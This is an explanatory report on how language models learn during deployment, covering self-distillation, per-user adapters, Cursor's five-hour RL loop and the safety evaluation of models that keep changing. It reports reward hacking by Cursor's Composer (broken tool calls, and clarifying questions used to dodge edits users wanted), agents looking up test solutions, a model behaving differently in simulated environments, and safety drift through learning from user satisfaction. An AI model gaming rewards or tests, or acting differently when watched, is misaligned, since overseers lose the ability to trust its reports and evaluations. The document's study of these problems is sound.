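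A model can often correct its behaviour after one remark from a user, as long as the remark stays in context. *On-policy self-distillation* tries to move that correction into the weights. The model first answers a request x in the normal way, producing an answer y. The training software then obtains some extra information z, such as the user's next message, notes from earlier work or a reference solution. A frozen copy of the same model reads z along with x, and the software records the probability it gives to each token of y. Finally, the software adjusts the weights so that the model without z comes closer to the copy with z:

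loss = Σₜ KL( model given x ‖ frozen copy given x and z )

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a single token that the model wrote, the direction of the change depends on

signal = ln( probability with z ÷ probability without z )

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of the added words from, say, 60% to 3%, their signal is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3, and training makes them much less likely. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the signals are close to zero and the weights hardly change.

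Self-distillation doesn't need a program to grade answers, and it provides a target for every token, whereas a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per attempt. It is "on-policy" because the model trains on its own answers. The frozen, informed copy would also have written most of the tokens in those answers, so the updates should be small and concentrated where the new information matters. But the copy's targets can reflect only what the model can work out from its context, so if the model misreads a user's complaint, training makes the error permanent.

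### What three experiments needed, and what the models forgot

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They selected 14,000 conversations in which users had asked for corrections or shown dissatisfaction, from a subset that makes up about 3% of the collection. These yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a request, an answer and a follow-up. Training on them raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The model also improved slightly in mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge.

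Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave smaller gains, 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and lowered mathematics and coding scores by 0.6 points. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding. These losses are small, as are most of the gains. The experiment was also not fully on-policy, because older OpenAI models had written the answers in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers did far worse, cutting the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

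The researchers also had language models play users with particular tastes, such as a preference for short, casual answers. A judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user reversed its tastes after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new ones. In another test, the model stored three compatible preferences in its weights in turn, with 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. But the original model performed about as well, with no interactions, when its prompt included a short description of the user.

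Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, trained a model on two small text games whose rules it had to discover. In Frozen Lake it crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target. The model played 15 to 50 games, wrote down general lessons, and then went through self-distillation with the lessons as the extra information z. Each round of training used another 1,280 or 6,400 games.

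On Frozen Lake, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with the lessons in context, and 31.1% after training, with the lessons removed. On a separate test of following instructions, the trained model stayed close to its original score, while a version trained on answers written by the informed copy did clearly worse. Raw game records helped little. On Sokoban, they raised a larger model's success rate from 7.5% to 10.9% in context, but it was only 7.8% after training. Extracted lessons raised it to 18.2% in context and 21.4% after training. A person would probably understand Frozen Lake's 3 × 3 grid after a few games, so winning 31% after more than a thousand is a modest result.

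The June experiment comes closest to learning on the job, because each situation occurred only once. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 100 scenarios in which it had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The other model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. CLaaS stores each conversation with a score from a checking program, and trains a small set of added weights while the model keeps working. The system ran on two H100s, one for training and one for inference. The researchers split the scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested the model after each group.

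| Method | Success on later groups, before training on them | Points lost on earlier groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

A gain of 48 points from 100 scenarios is the best sample efficiency of the three experiments, but some of it reflects the set-up. The final rate covers scenarios that the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% on later groups is a better guide to performance in new situations. The weak result for examples in context may also be due more to this baseline than to the use of context in general, since it did worse than no adaptation. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the table would not show a loss in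 other areas, such as mathematics.

### Forgetting over several rounds of training

Later experiments with broader tests are less encouraging. In *OPDArena* (October 2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues trained five models on 50,000 maths problems and measured the change in their scores on five maths tests and seven tests of other abilities. The table shows the changes in percentage points for three of the models.

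| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: maths / other | Qwen3-4B: maths / other | Qwen3-8B: maths / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | +9.8 / −4.5 | +14.9 / −2.9 | +16.0 / −2.8 |
| RL with checked answers | +6.5 / +0.2 | +10.0 / +0.7 | +14.1 / +0.8 |
| Self-distillation with a reference solution as z | −0.6 / −0.5 | +1.1 / 0.0 | −3.0 / −0.1 |

Imitation produced the largest gains in mathematics and the largest losses elsewhere. Self-distillation caused almost no forgetting but also almost no learning, possibly because these were raw pretrained models that had never learned to follow instructions and may have been poor at using a reference solution in context. When the researchers instead used the RL-trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original, the copy gained about as much in mathematics as the teacher had, with little or no loss elsewhere. Distillation can therefore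 move a skill into a model's weights once a teacher model has it.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each model's predictions changed on mathematics and on other subjects. For Qwen3-8B, imitation changed predictions on other subjects 43% as much as on mathematics, compared with 7% for RL and 8% for self-distillation. Models whose predictions on other subjects changed more also forgot more, so developers can monitor these changes during training as a warning sign.

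*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test closer to continued use, in which the same model learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. After the first stage, a self-distilled model scored 56.4% on a maths test, compared with 32.7% for the original model and 44.7% for one trained with GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem. After all four stages, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34.4% in maths and scored 9.9% on tool use, where the original had scored 48.9%. Another version's scores fell to nearly zero during the sequence. The GRPO model finished above the original in every category.

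Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the dense training signal. Because every token is a target, the student learns any quirk of the teacher many times within one answer. If the teacher is then updated from the student, the quirk is stronger in the next round. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised one maths score from 34.4% to 55.0%. The losses were worst on tasks similar enough to the new material for the updates to affect them but too different to benefit.

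This seems to contradict CLaaS, where self-distillation caused the least forgetting. The most likely reason is that CLaaS used one kind of task and changed only a small set of added weights, while Wang and colleagues moved between four fields. An office assistant would also move between different kinds of work, so Wang and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. GRPO has a different drawback, as Fallah and colleagues note, because it needs several attempts at the same problem, and a deployed agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again. PPO and REINFORCE++ can learn from a single attempt, but they gained much less in CLaaS.

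### Where computing power can replace data

Replay can also help when new data is scarce. CLaaS stored each conversation so that training could use it more than once. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the researchers raised the maximum age of a stored conversation from 1 weight update to 25, but training became unstable at 50 because the model had changed so much that the old conversations no longer resembled its behaviour. Self-distillation still worked at 50. More computing power can therefore increase what a model learns from each example, but only up to a limit that depends on the method.

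*Test-time training* updates the weights while the model is in use. In one kind, the model trains on each incoming text, adjusting a small set of weights as it reads, so it does not have to keep every token in its cache. Another kind rewards the model without being given the correct answer. *TTRL*, described in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), has a model attempt a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

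Here compute takes the place of a human marker. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, those majorities are wrong about 85% and 98% of the time. More attempts make the reward more consistent, but whether it is right depends on which answer the model already tended to pick.

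The most ambitious substitute for data is practice in a simulator. The standard example is EfficientZero, which came a few years after DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to Patel, it would probably beat a human novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. At the usual 15 decisions a second, two hours gives the program about 108,000 decisions. But EfficientZero also learns a model of the game from its own play and uses it to try out dozens of continuations before each move. At 50 continuations per move, it would explore more than 5 million. It needs about as much real experience as the novice but far more calculation, so whether it learns as efficiently as a person depends on whether simulated play counts as experience.

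Faster chips directly speed up learning in this arrangement, because a program with ten times the compute can practise ten times as much between real moves. The gain depends on the simulator's accuracy. If it predicts each step correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, a sequence of T steps is right with probability q^T. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 61% for 50 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Training also steers the program towards whatever earns a reward, even when the reward comes from a mistake in the simulator. An Atari game has fixed rules, so more play quickly exposes such mistakes. For chess or Go, a programmer can write the rules down exactly, so the simulator makes no errors.

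Newer work tries to extend the idea to less tidy settings. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. DreamGym has a reasoning model imitate how an environment responds and invent tasks to practise on, while Early Experience has agents explore an environment repeatedly and learn from the consequences without a reward. Dong, Liang and colleagues object that synthetic experience can be no better than the simulator that produces it, and that learning from exploration has mostly been limited to simple text games or lacked a reliable check on success. The harness that solved public ARC-AGI-3 games by writing their rules as a program was more successful, perhaps because a short program can capture such rules exactly.

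Software for office work falls in between. Patel thinks agents have been slow to learn to use websites because developers can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout. They have to build copies of shops, email programs and chat tools, which so far takes a lot of human labour. He expects this to become much easier once AI systems can write accurate copies themselves. He also imagines a "dream" command, which he calls speculative, that would make a model use a large amount of compute to build practice tasks from a user's recent work and train on them. A model can simulate a spreadsheet quite well, but it would need to know a client to simulate their reaction to a proposal, and that knowledge is what it is trying to gain. No one can replay an election or a court case to see which argument decided it.

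### The cost of separate weights for each user

Pooling everyone's experience in one model avoids the shortage of data per user, but such a model can't learn things that differ between users. The cheapest alternative is a low-rank adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices A and B, and the model uses

W + B · A

A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *SPRInG* (2026) puts the storage for one user's rank-8 adapter at about 6.2 MB with 16-bit numbers, plus 0.3 MB of stored examples. Storing both for a million users would take about 6.5 TB.

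An adapter needs very little memory compared with a long context. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama 3 70B would take up about 33 MB, as much as the model's cache needs for 100 tokens. Learning through weights therefore avoids the memory limit on long contexts almost completely, provided that training can store the right information in them.

Most of what a user's adapter learns may be common to other users. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. They built a system with a shared bank of adjustments and only eight numbers per user. They estimate that it would need 151 MB for 1,024 users, compared with 8.6 GB for private adapters of 4.19 million weights each, and it did better than private adapters on all six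 of their tasks. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) reports using up to 96 times less memory with nearly the same performance. The Sui study used an old 7-billion-weight model and roughly 100 users per task, so eight numbers are probably enough to capture someone's taste in headlines but too few to capture how to do a job.

Private weights did not always beat simpler methods in the study by Sui and colleagues. On one classification task, looking up a user's past examples gave 81.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for a private adapter and 82.2% for their own system. The private adapter was better at predicting a user's ratings, with a typical error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.50 for looking up examples.

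Updating the adapters continuously takes some extra computation. *WASP* (2026) aims to keep the computation for each update independent of the length of a user's history, so that the system doesn't have to reprocess all the old conversations. The work of safety testing is harder to reduce, because a company with a million adapters has a million slightly different models to check. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell honest feedback from a user's attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

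A large firm could afford its own full copy of the weights. For Llama 3 70B, the weights take up 140 GB, which requires two H100s before counting any space for context. If the firm has enough work to keep those chips busy, its own copy costs little more than a shared one. A small firm would pay for chips that sit idle most of the day.

### Compute, the objective and the data

The training takes surprisingly little compute. If each WildChat interaction has about 1,000 tokens, the 50,000 interactions contain 50 million. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training an 8-billion-weight model on them once takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two hours on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed. Running the frozen copy adds about a third. Even the six-month work record from the last section, with 625 million tokens, would take a 70-billion-weight model only about 180 chip-hours. Chips ten times as fast would cut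 this to 18, but the model would learn no more from the record. Compute would start to matter if a company did this for all its users, since ten million such users would need about 400,000 H100s running continuously.

The training objective is a bigger obstacle. Patel argues that a model trained to predict the transcript of every working day would learn to recite transcripts rather than learn the few lessons that would make it better at the job. Dong, Ye and colleagues' result with raw game records supports him. Among the alternatives, imitation causes too much forgetting, the RL methods that forget least need repeated attempts, and self-distillation is still fragile when the subject changes. Patel suspects the loss function more than the architecture, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with this, although the longest of these tests covered only four subjects or 1,500 interactions.

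Data would remain a problem even with a good objective. Only about 3% of the WildChat conversations passed the filter for useful feedback, and many results of work arrive months later. Learning from deployment already works where users supply a clear target. Tencent's code-completion system in *Echo* trained on the code that developers kept after correcting its suggestions, which is a more precise record of the right answer than most other jobs leave. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

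In Patel's scenario for late 2027, a user rates the model's week of work with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only a thumbs-up starts the distillation. At 5 million tokens a day, the model would get one bit of outside feedback for the 25 million tokens of experience in a five-day week. Everything else it learned would have to come from what it worked out for itself during the week.

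## Learning from live users: the speed of the feedback loop

Programmers judge a model's work sooner than most users do, because they often keep, change or delete its code within the hour. The company Cursor uses these reactions to retrain Composer, the coding model in its programming tool, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

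### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding models on practice tasks in copies of real programming environments. It is fairly easy to copy a computer but much harder to imitate the person giving it instructions, so a model can do well in practice and still annoy its users. Live training uses real requests and real reactions instead. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
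2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program works out how to change the weights to earn more reward, and changes them.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for lost abilities. One of the tests is CursorBench, a private set of engineering tasks that come mostly from the company's own code.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle collects reactions to it.

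The loop has to be quick because users' reactions to an old checkpoint are a poor guide to improving a new one. With a five-hour cycle, nearly all of Cursor's data comes from the version it is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests, where some users got the new version and others the old one, edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often. If 80 of every 100 edits had survived before, about 82 would survive now. Users also sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and their waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without error ranges or the number of cycles behind them, so they show that the loop can work but not how quickly it improves a model.

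Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first threw out any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

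Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when the work isn't done, while in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. This is plausible for obvious failures, but a user who gets a sensible-looking clarifying question may not see anything wrong. Cursor's staff found the clarifying questions by watching a chart.

### What other live systems learn

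Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

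A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward was supposed to teach Tab when to make no suggestion. Composer received a similar zero reward for asking questions, but this led it to avoid work that users wanted.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next update. That is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, though many of them produce no suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from leaving out bad ones.

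Recommendation systems update faster still. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to predict what users will click, like or buy. Most of the model consists of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or product. The rest is a neural network that all users share. A click changes only the embeddings involved, so ByteDance sends just the changed ones to the live system about every minute. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, at 4 bytes per number, the update is about 400 MB, while the whole model takes up several terabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day.

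| System | What it learns | Feedback | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | What each user will respond to now | Clicks, likes, purchases | About a minute for embeddings, a day for the shared network |
| Cursor Tab | Which edits to suggest, and when | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | How to carry out programming tasks | Users' responses to the model's work | About 5 hours |

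Monolith updates about 300 times as often as Composer, but this doesn't make it a better learner. It tracks users' tastes, which can change within minutes, whereas the rules of a programming language stay much the same for years.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much frequent updates help. They trained a small model on five days of advertising data and then updated it at different intervals over the next two days. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one.

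| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours added 0.24 points, and updating ten times as often added another 0.14. Cutting the interval from an hour to 30 minutes made almost no difference. On one of ByteDance's own advertising models, live updates improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, perhaps because that model went out of date much faster. Faster loops seem to help most when what the system is learning changes quickly, and extra speed helps less once updates keep pace with those changes.

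### How much of the loop is calculation

Faster chips shorten only the part of the loop that consists of calculation:

loop time = collecting reactions + calculation + checks by people + release

Cursor hasn't published how its five hours divide, so suppose that everything the chips do, including running the tests, takes one hour and the other steps take four.

| Chip speed | Calculation | Other steps | Whole loop |
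|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 60 min | 4 h | 5 h |
| 1.49 times as fast | 40 min | 4 h | 4 h 40 min |
| 10 times as fast | 6 min | 4 h | 4 h 6 min |
| Infinitely fast | 0 min | 4 h | 4 h |

If calculation takes one hour of Cursor's five-hour loop, infinitely fast chips would let it release six versions a day instead of about five. If calculation takes four hours, the same chips would cut the loop to one hour, so the benefit of faster chips depends on how much of the loop is spent on calculation.

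The little evidence available suggests that calculation takes up a small part of the five-hour cycle. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about Composer 2, covers training on simulated tasks, where one update of a model with about a trillion weights took 5 to 15 minutes. Sending a complete copy of the weights, about a terabyte, to data centres around the world would have been slow. Each update changed only some of the weights, so the engineers sent just the changes, about a twentieth of the data, which took a few minutes. If live training needs only a few updates per cycle, most of the five hours must go to collecting reactions, testing and release.

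Developers can also overlap the steps. In the simulated training, waiting for every attempt to finish before updating the weights would have left about half the chips idle. Cursor and its partner Fireworks ran the attempts and the updates continuously, so the model learned from attempts by a slightly older version. A live system could do the same and release more often, but each release would reflect older reactions. It also wouldn't get more feedback, because the number of reactions in a day depends on how many people use the product.

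Computing power matters more for the training that comes before the live loop. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 through further pretraining and then large-scale RL on tasks designed to resemble real use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for the next version, Composer 2.5. According to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), Cursor said in April that a lack of computing capacity was holding back its models, and it began to train on SpaceX's Colossus data centres. More chips can therefore speed up Composer's improvement a good deal even if they barely shorten the live loop.

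### How much feedback a small improvement needs

Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and that training needs large batches of reactions before it makes progress. Users accept bad code when they are in a hurry and reject good code when they change their minds. Averaging over n independent reactions reduces this noise, but only with the square root of n:

standard error = σ / √n

σ is the standard deviation of a single reaction. Detecting a signal one tenth as large requires a standard error one tenth as large, and therefore a hundred times as many reactions. Those reactions have to come from users, even if chips can process them.

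For an A/B test on a yes-or-no outcome, a common rule of thumb is

users' reactions per group ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. Suppose that users keep half of a model's edits. Detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 40,000 reactions in each group, or 80,000 in all. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point takes 8 million. Tab receives that many requests in about half an hour, although not every request produces a reaction. A company whose staff give an internal assistant 1,000 ratings a day would need 80 days to detect the larger gain and about 22 years to detect the smaller one.

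Training can change a model without first proving that each change helps, so the model can learn something from much less data than that proof would require. But the direction of each update has the same kind of error, and the gap between a product with millions of users and one with a thousand remains large.

### Late, rare and unrepeatable outcomes

Some outcomes arrive long after the model has acted. Users of ByteDance's recommendation system, Monolith, may take days to buy something it has shown them. Monolith therefore stores the data it used for each recommendation and matches it to the purchase later. The data is kept on disk because it would not fit in memory. The system still cannot learn from a purchase until the purchase happens. If a result takes 90 days to appear and Cursor releases a version every five hours, 432 versions will have come out by then, and the feedback will be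 about a model that has long been replaced.

Instead of waiting for the final outcome, a developer can train on an earlier sign of success, as Cursor does when it counts the edits that users keep. The earlier the sign, the more likely it is to differ from what the user wants. For example, a user may keep an edit for months before anyone finds a bug in it.

Late feedback is also harder to trace to a cause. Robinson (2026) says in *Recursive Model Improvement* that one long session by Cursor's agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A poor result at the end doesn't show which tool call or piece of reasoning went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used self-distillation, adding a short hint at the point where the model could have done better. This gives a more precise signal, but only after something has identified the mistake.

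Better models may make the feedback slower. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. A model that can work alone for a week would get at most one such judgment a week from each task.

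Rare events are a separate problem. Suppose that a coding agent deletes a customer's data once in every 100,000 sessions. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would see this about once every 100 days, and there is a 37% chance that it would see no case in its first 100,000 sessions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that systems with a reliable reward should keep learning after release, warns that a learning system may treat such events as impossible. Waiting for more cases also does harm, since a real customer loses data each time. Monolith, which faced a milder version of the problem, dropped users and items that appeared only a handful of times because the model had too little data to learn anything useful about them.

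A live user also usually gives the model only one attempt at a task, whereas the RL methods described earlier compare many attempts at the same problem. With a single attempt, success on an easy task looks the same as success on a hard one. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with 10%. The variance of a single result is 0.25. If the software could subtract each task's average success rate from its result, the variance would fall to 0.09, and about a third as much feedback would give the same precision. Software can achieve part of this reduction by estimating each task's difficulty beforehand.

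Building a business can't be replayed, just like the elections and court cases in the last section, but live learning is sometimes possible without replay. Behdin and colleagues describe a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to a new place and changes all the later choices, so the same situation never comes back. The system still learned from the results, and Lyft credits it with millions of extra rides and more than $30 million in added revenue a year. But a ride ends within minutes or hours, and Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, while an agent that helps to run one business waits longer for results and gets far fewer of them.

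### Pooling experience across copies

More chips can indirectly increase the supply of feedback by letting a developer run more copies of a model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that digital systems have a large advantage over people because identical copies can each learn from different data and then share their weight changes, so that every copy gains from what all of them have learned. People share knowledge more slowly, mostly through language.

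A million copies of an AI system, each working eight hours, would collect 8 million hours of experience in a day, or about 4,000 years of full-time work for one person. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading developer's compute goes to inference, and almost none of that work currently improves the model. Patel expects that by the end of 2027, learning from such experience will be the main way AI systems improve.

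Cursor and ByteDance already pool experience by training on reactions from all of their own users. Pooling helps with noise and rare events. With a hundred times as many sessions, a developer can detect a signal a tenth as large. At 10 million sessions a day, an agent that deletes data once in 100,000 sessions would do so about 100 times a day. That would be more than enough to learn from, although a developer should stop the agent long before it has deleted data that many times.

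Pooling feedback helps less with delay. The million copies would gather 4,000 working years of experience in one day, but none of the outcomes that take longer than a day to appear. Pooling also helps a model learn only what users have in common. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may follow unusual patterns. If Cursor divided its users into 100 equal groups and trained a version for each, every version would get 1% of the feedback, and the smallest signal it could detect would be ten times as large. Training low-rank adapters on a shared model would lose less of the benefit of pooling.

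Running more copies also requires more users with work for them to do. Additional chips help attract those users by lowering the price of a session and shortening the wait, but installing hardware doesn't produce users by itself.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A five-hour loop leaves little time for testing, and short tests miss small losses. If a model solves about half the tasks in a 500-task test, chance alone moves its score by about 2 points, so a loss of 0.1 points in one release is too small to detect. At one release every five hours, the same loss would add up to more than 14 points in 30 days. To catch this, the developer would need to compare each version with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

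Tests also become less useful as models improve. Robinson suggests replacing a test when models score around 90%, because it no longer separates good versions from better ones. Cursor found its agents looking up test solutions in a project's saved history or online. It now removes the history and restricts internet access during tests, but this makes them less like real programming, where people use both. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. Faster chips run more tests in the same time, but people still have to decide what a good test is and notice when a model has found a way around it.

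Outside tests depend even more on the model staying fixed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malicious software. Some users who need such code for legitimate security work then object to the refusals. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody intended to weaken it. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model in use.

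Another problem is that a model tested continuously may learn from the test questions and come to pass them without becoming safer. The Oxford post suggests requiring new tests once a model drifts past a set limit, keeping detailed records of every update, and separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that control its safe behaviour. None of these measures is fully developed. Cursor's system is easier to check than the invented assistant, because each checkpoint stays fixed while in use and Cursor tests it before release. But an outside team would struggle to complete an expert investigation in five hours.

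Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen model isn't necessarily safer, because its performance gets worse as the world changes. They recommend watching a learning system continuously and keeping an older version ready to replace it. Lyft alternated between its old and new matching systems in live use before introducing the new one everywhere, and its engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Keeping an older version ready works well for code suggestions, where a bad release annoys users for a few hours, but less well for a model that could do serious harm before anyone switched it off.

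Safety work has also delayed larger models that don't learn from live users. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026), and again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its instructions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).
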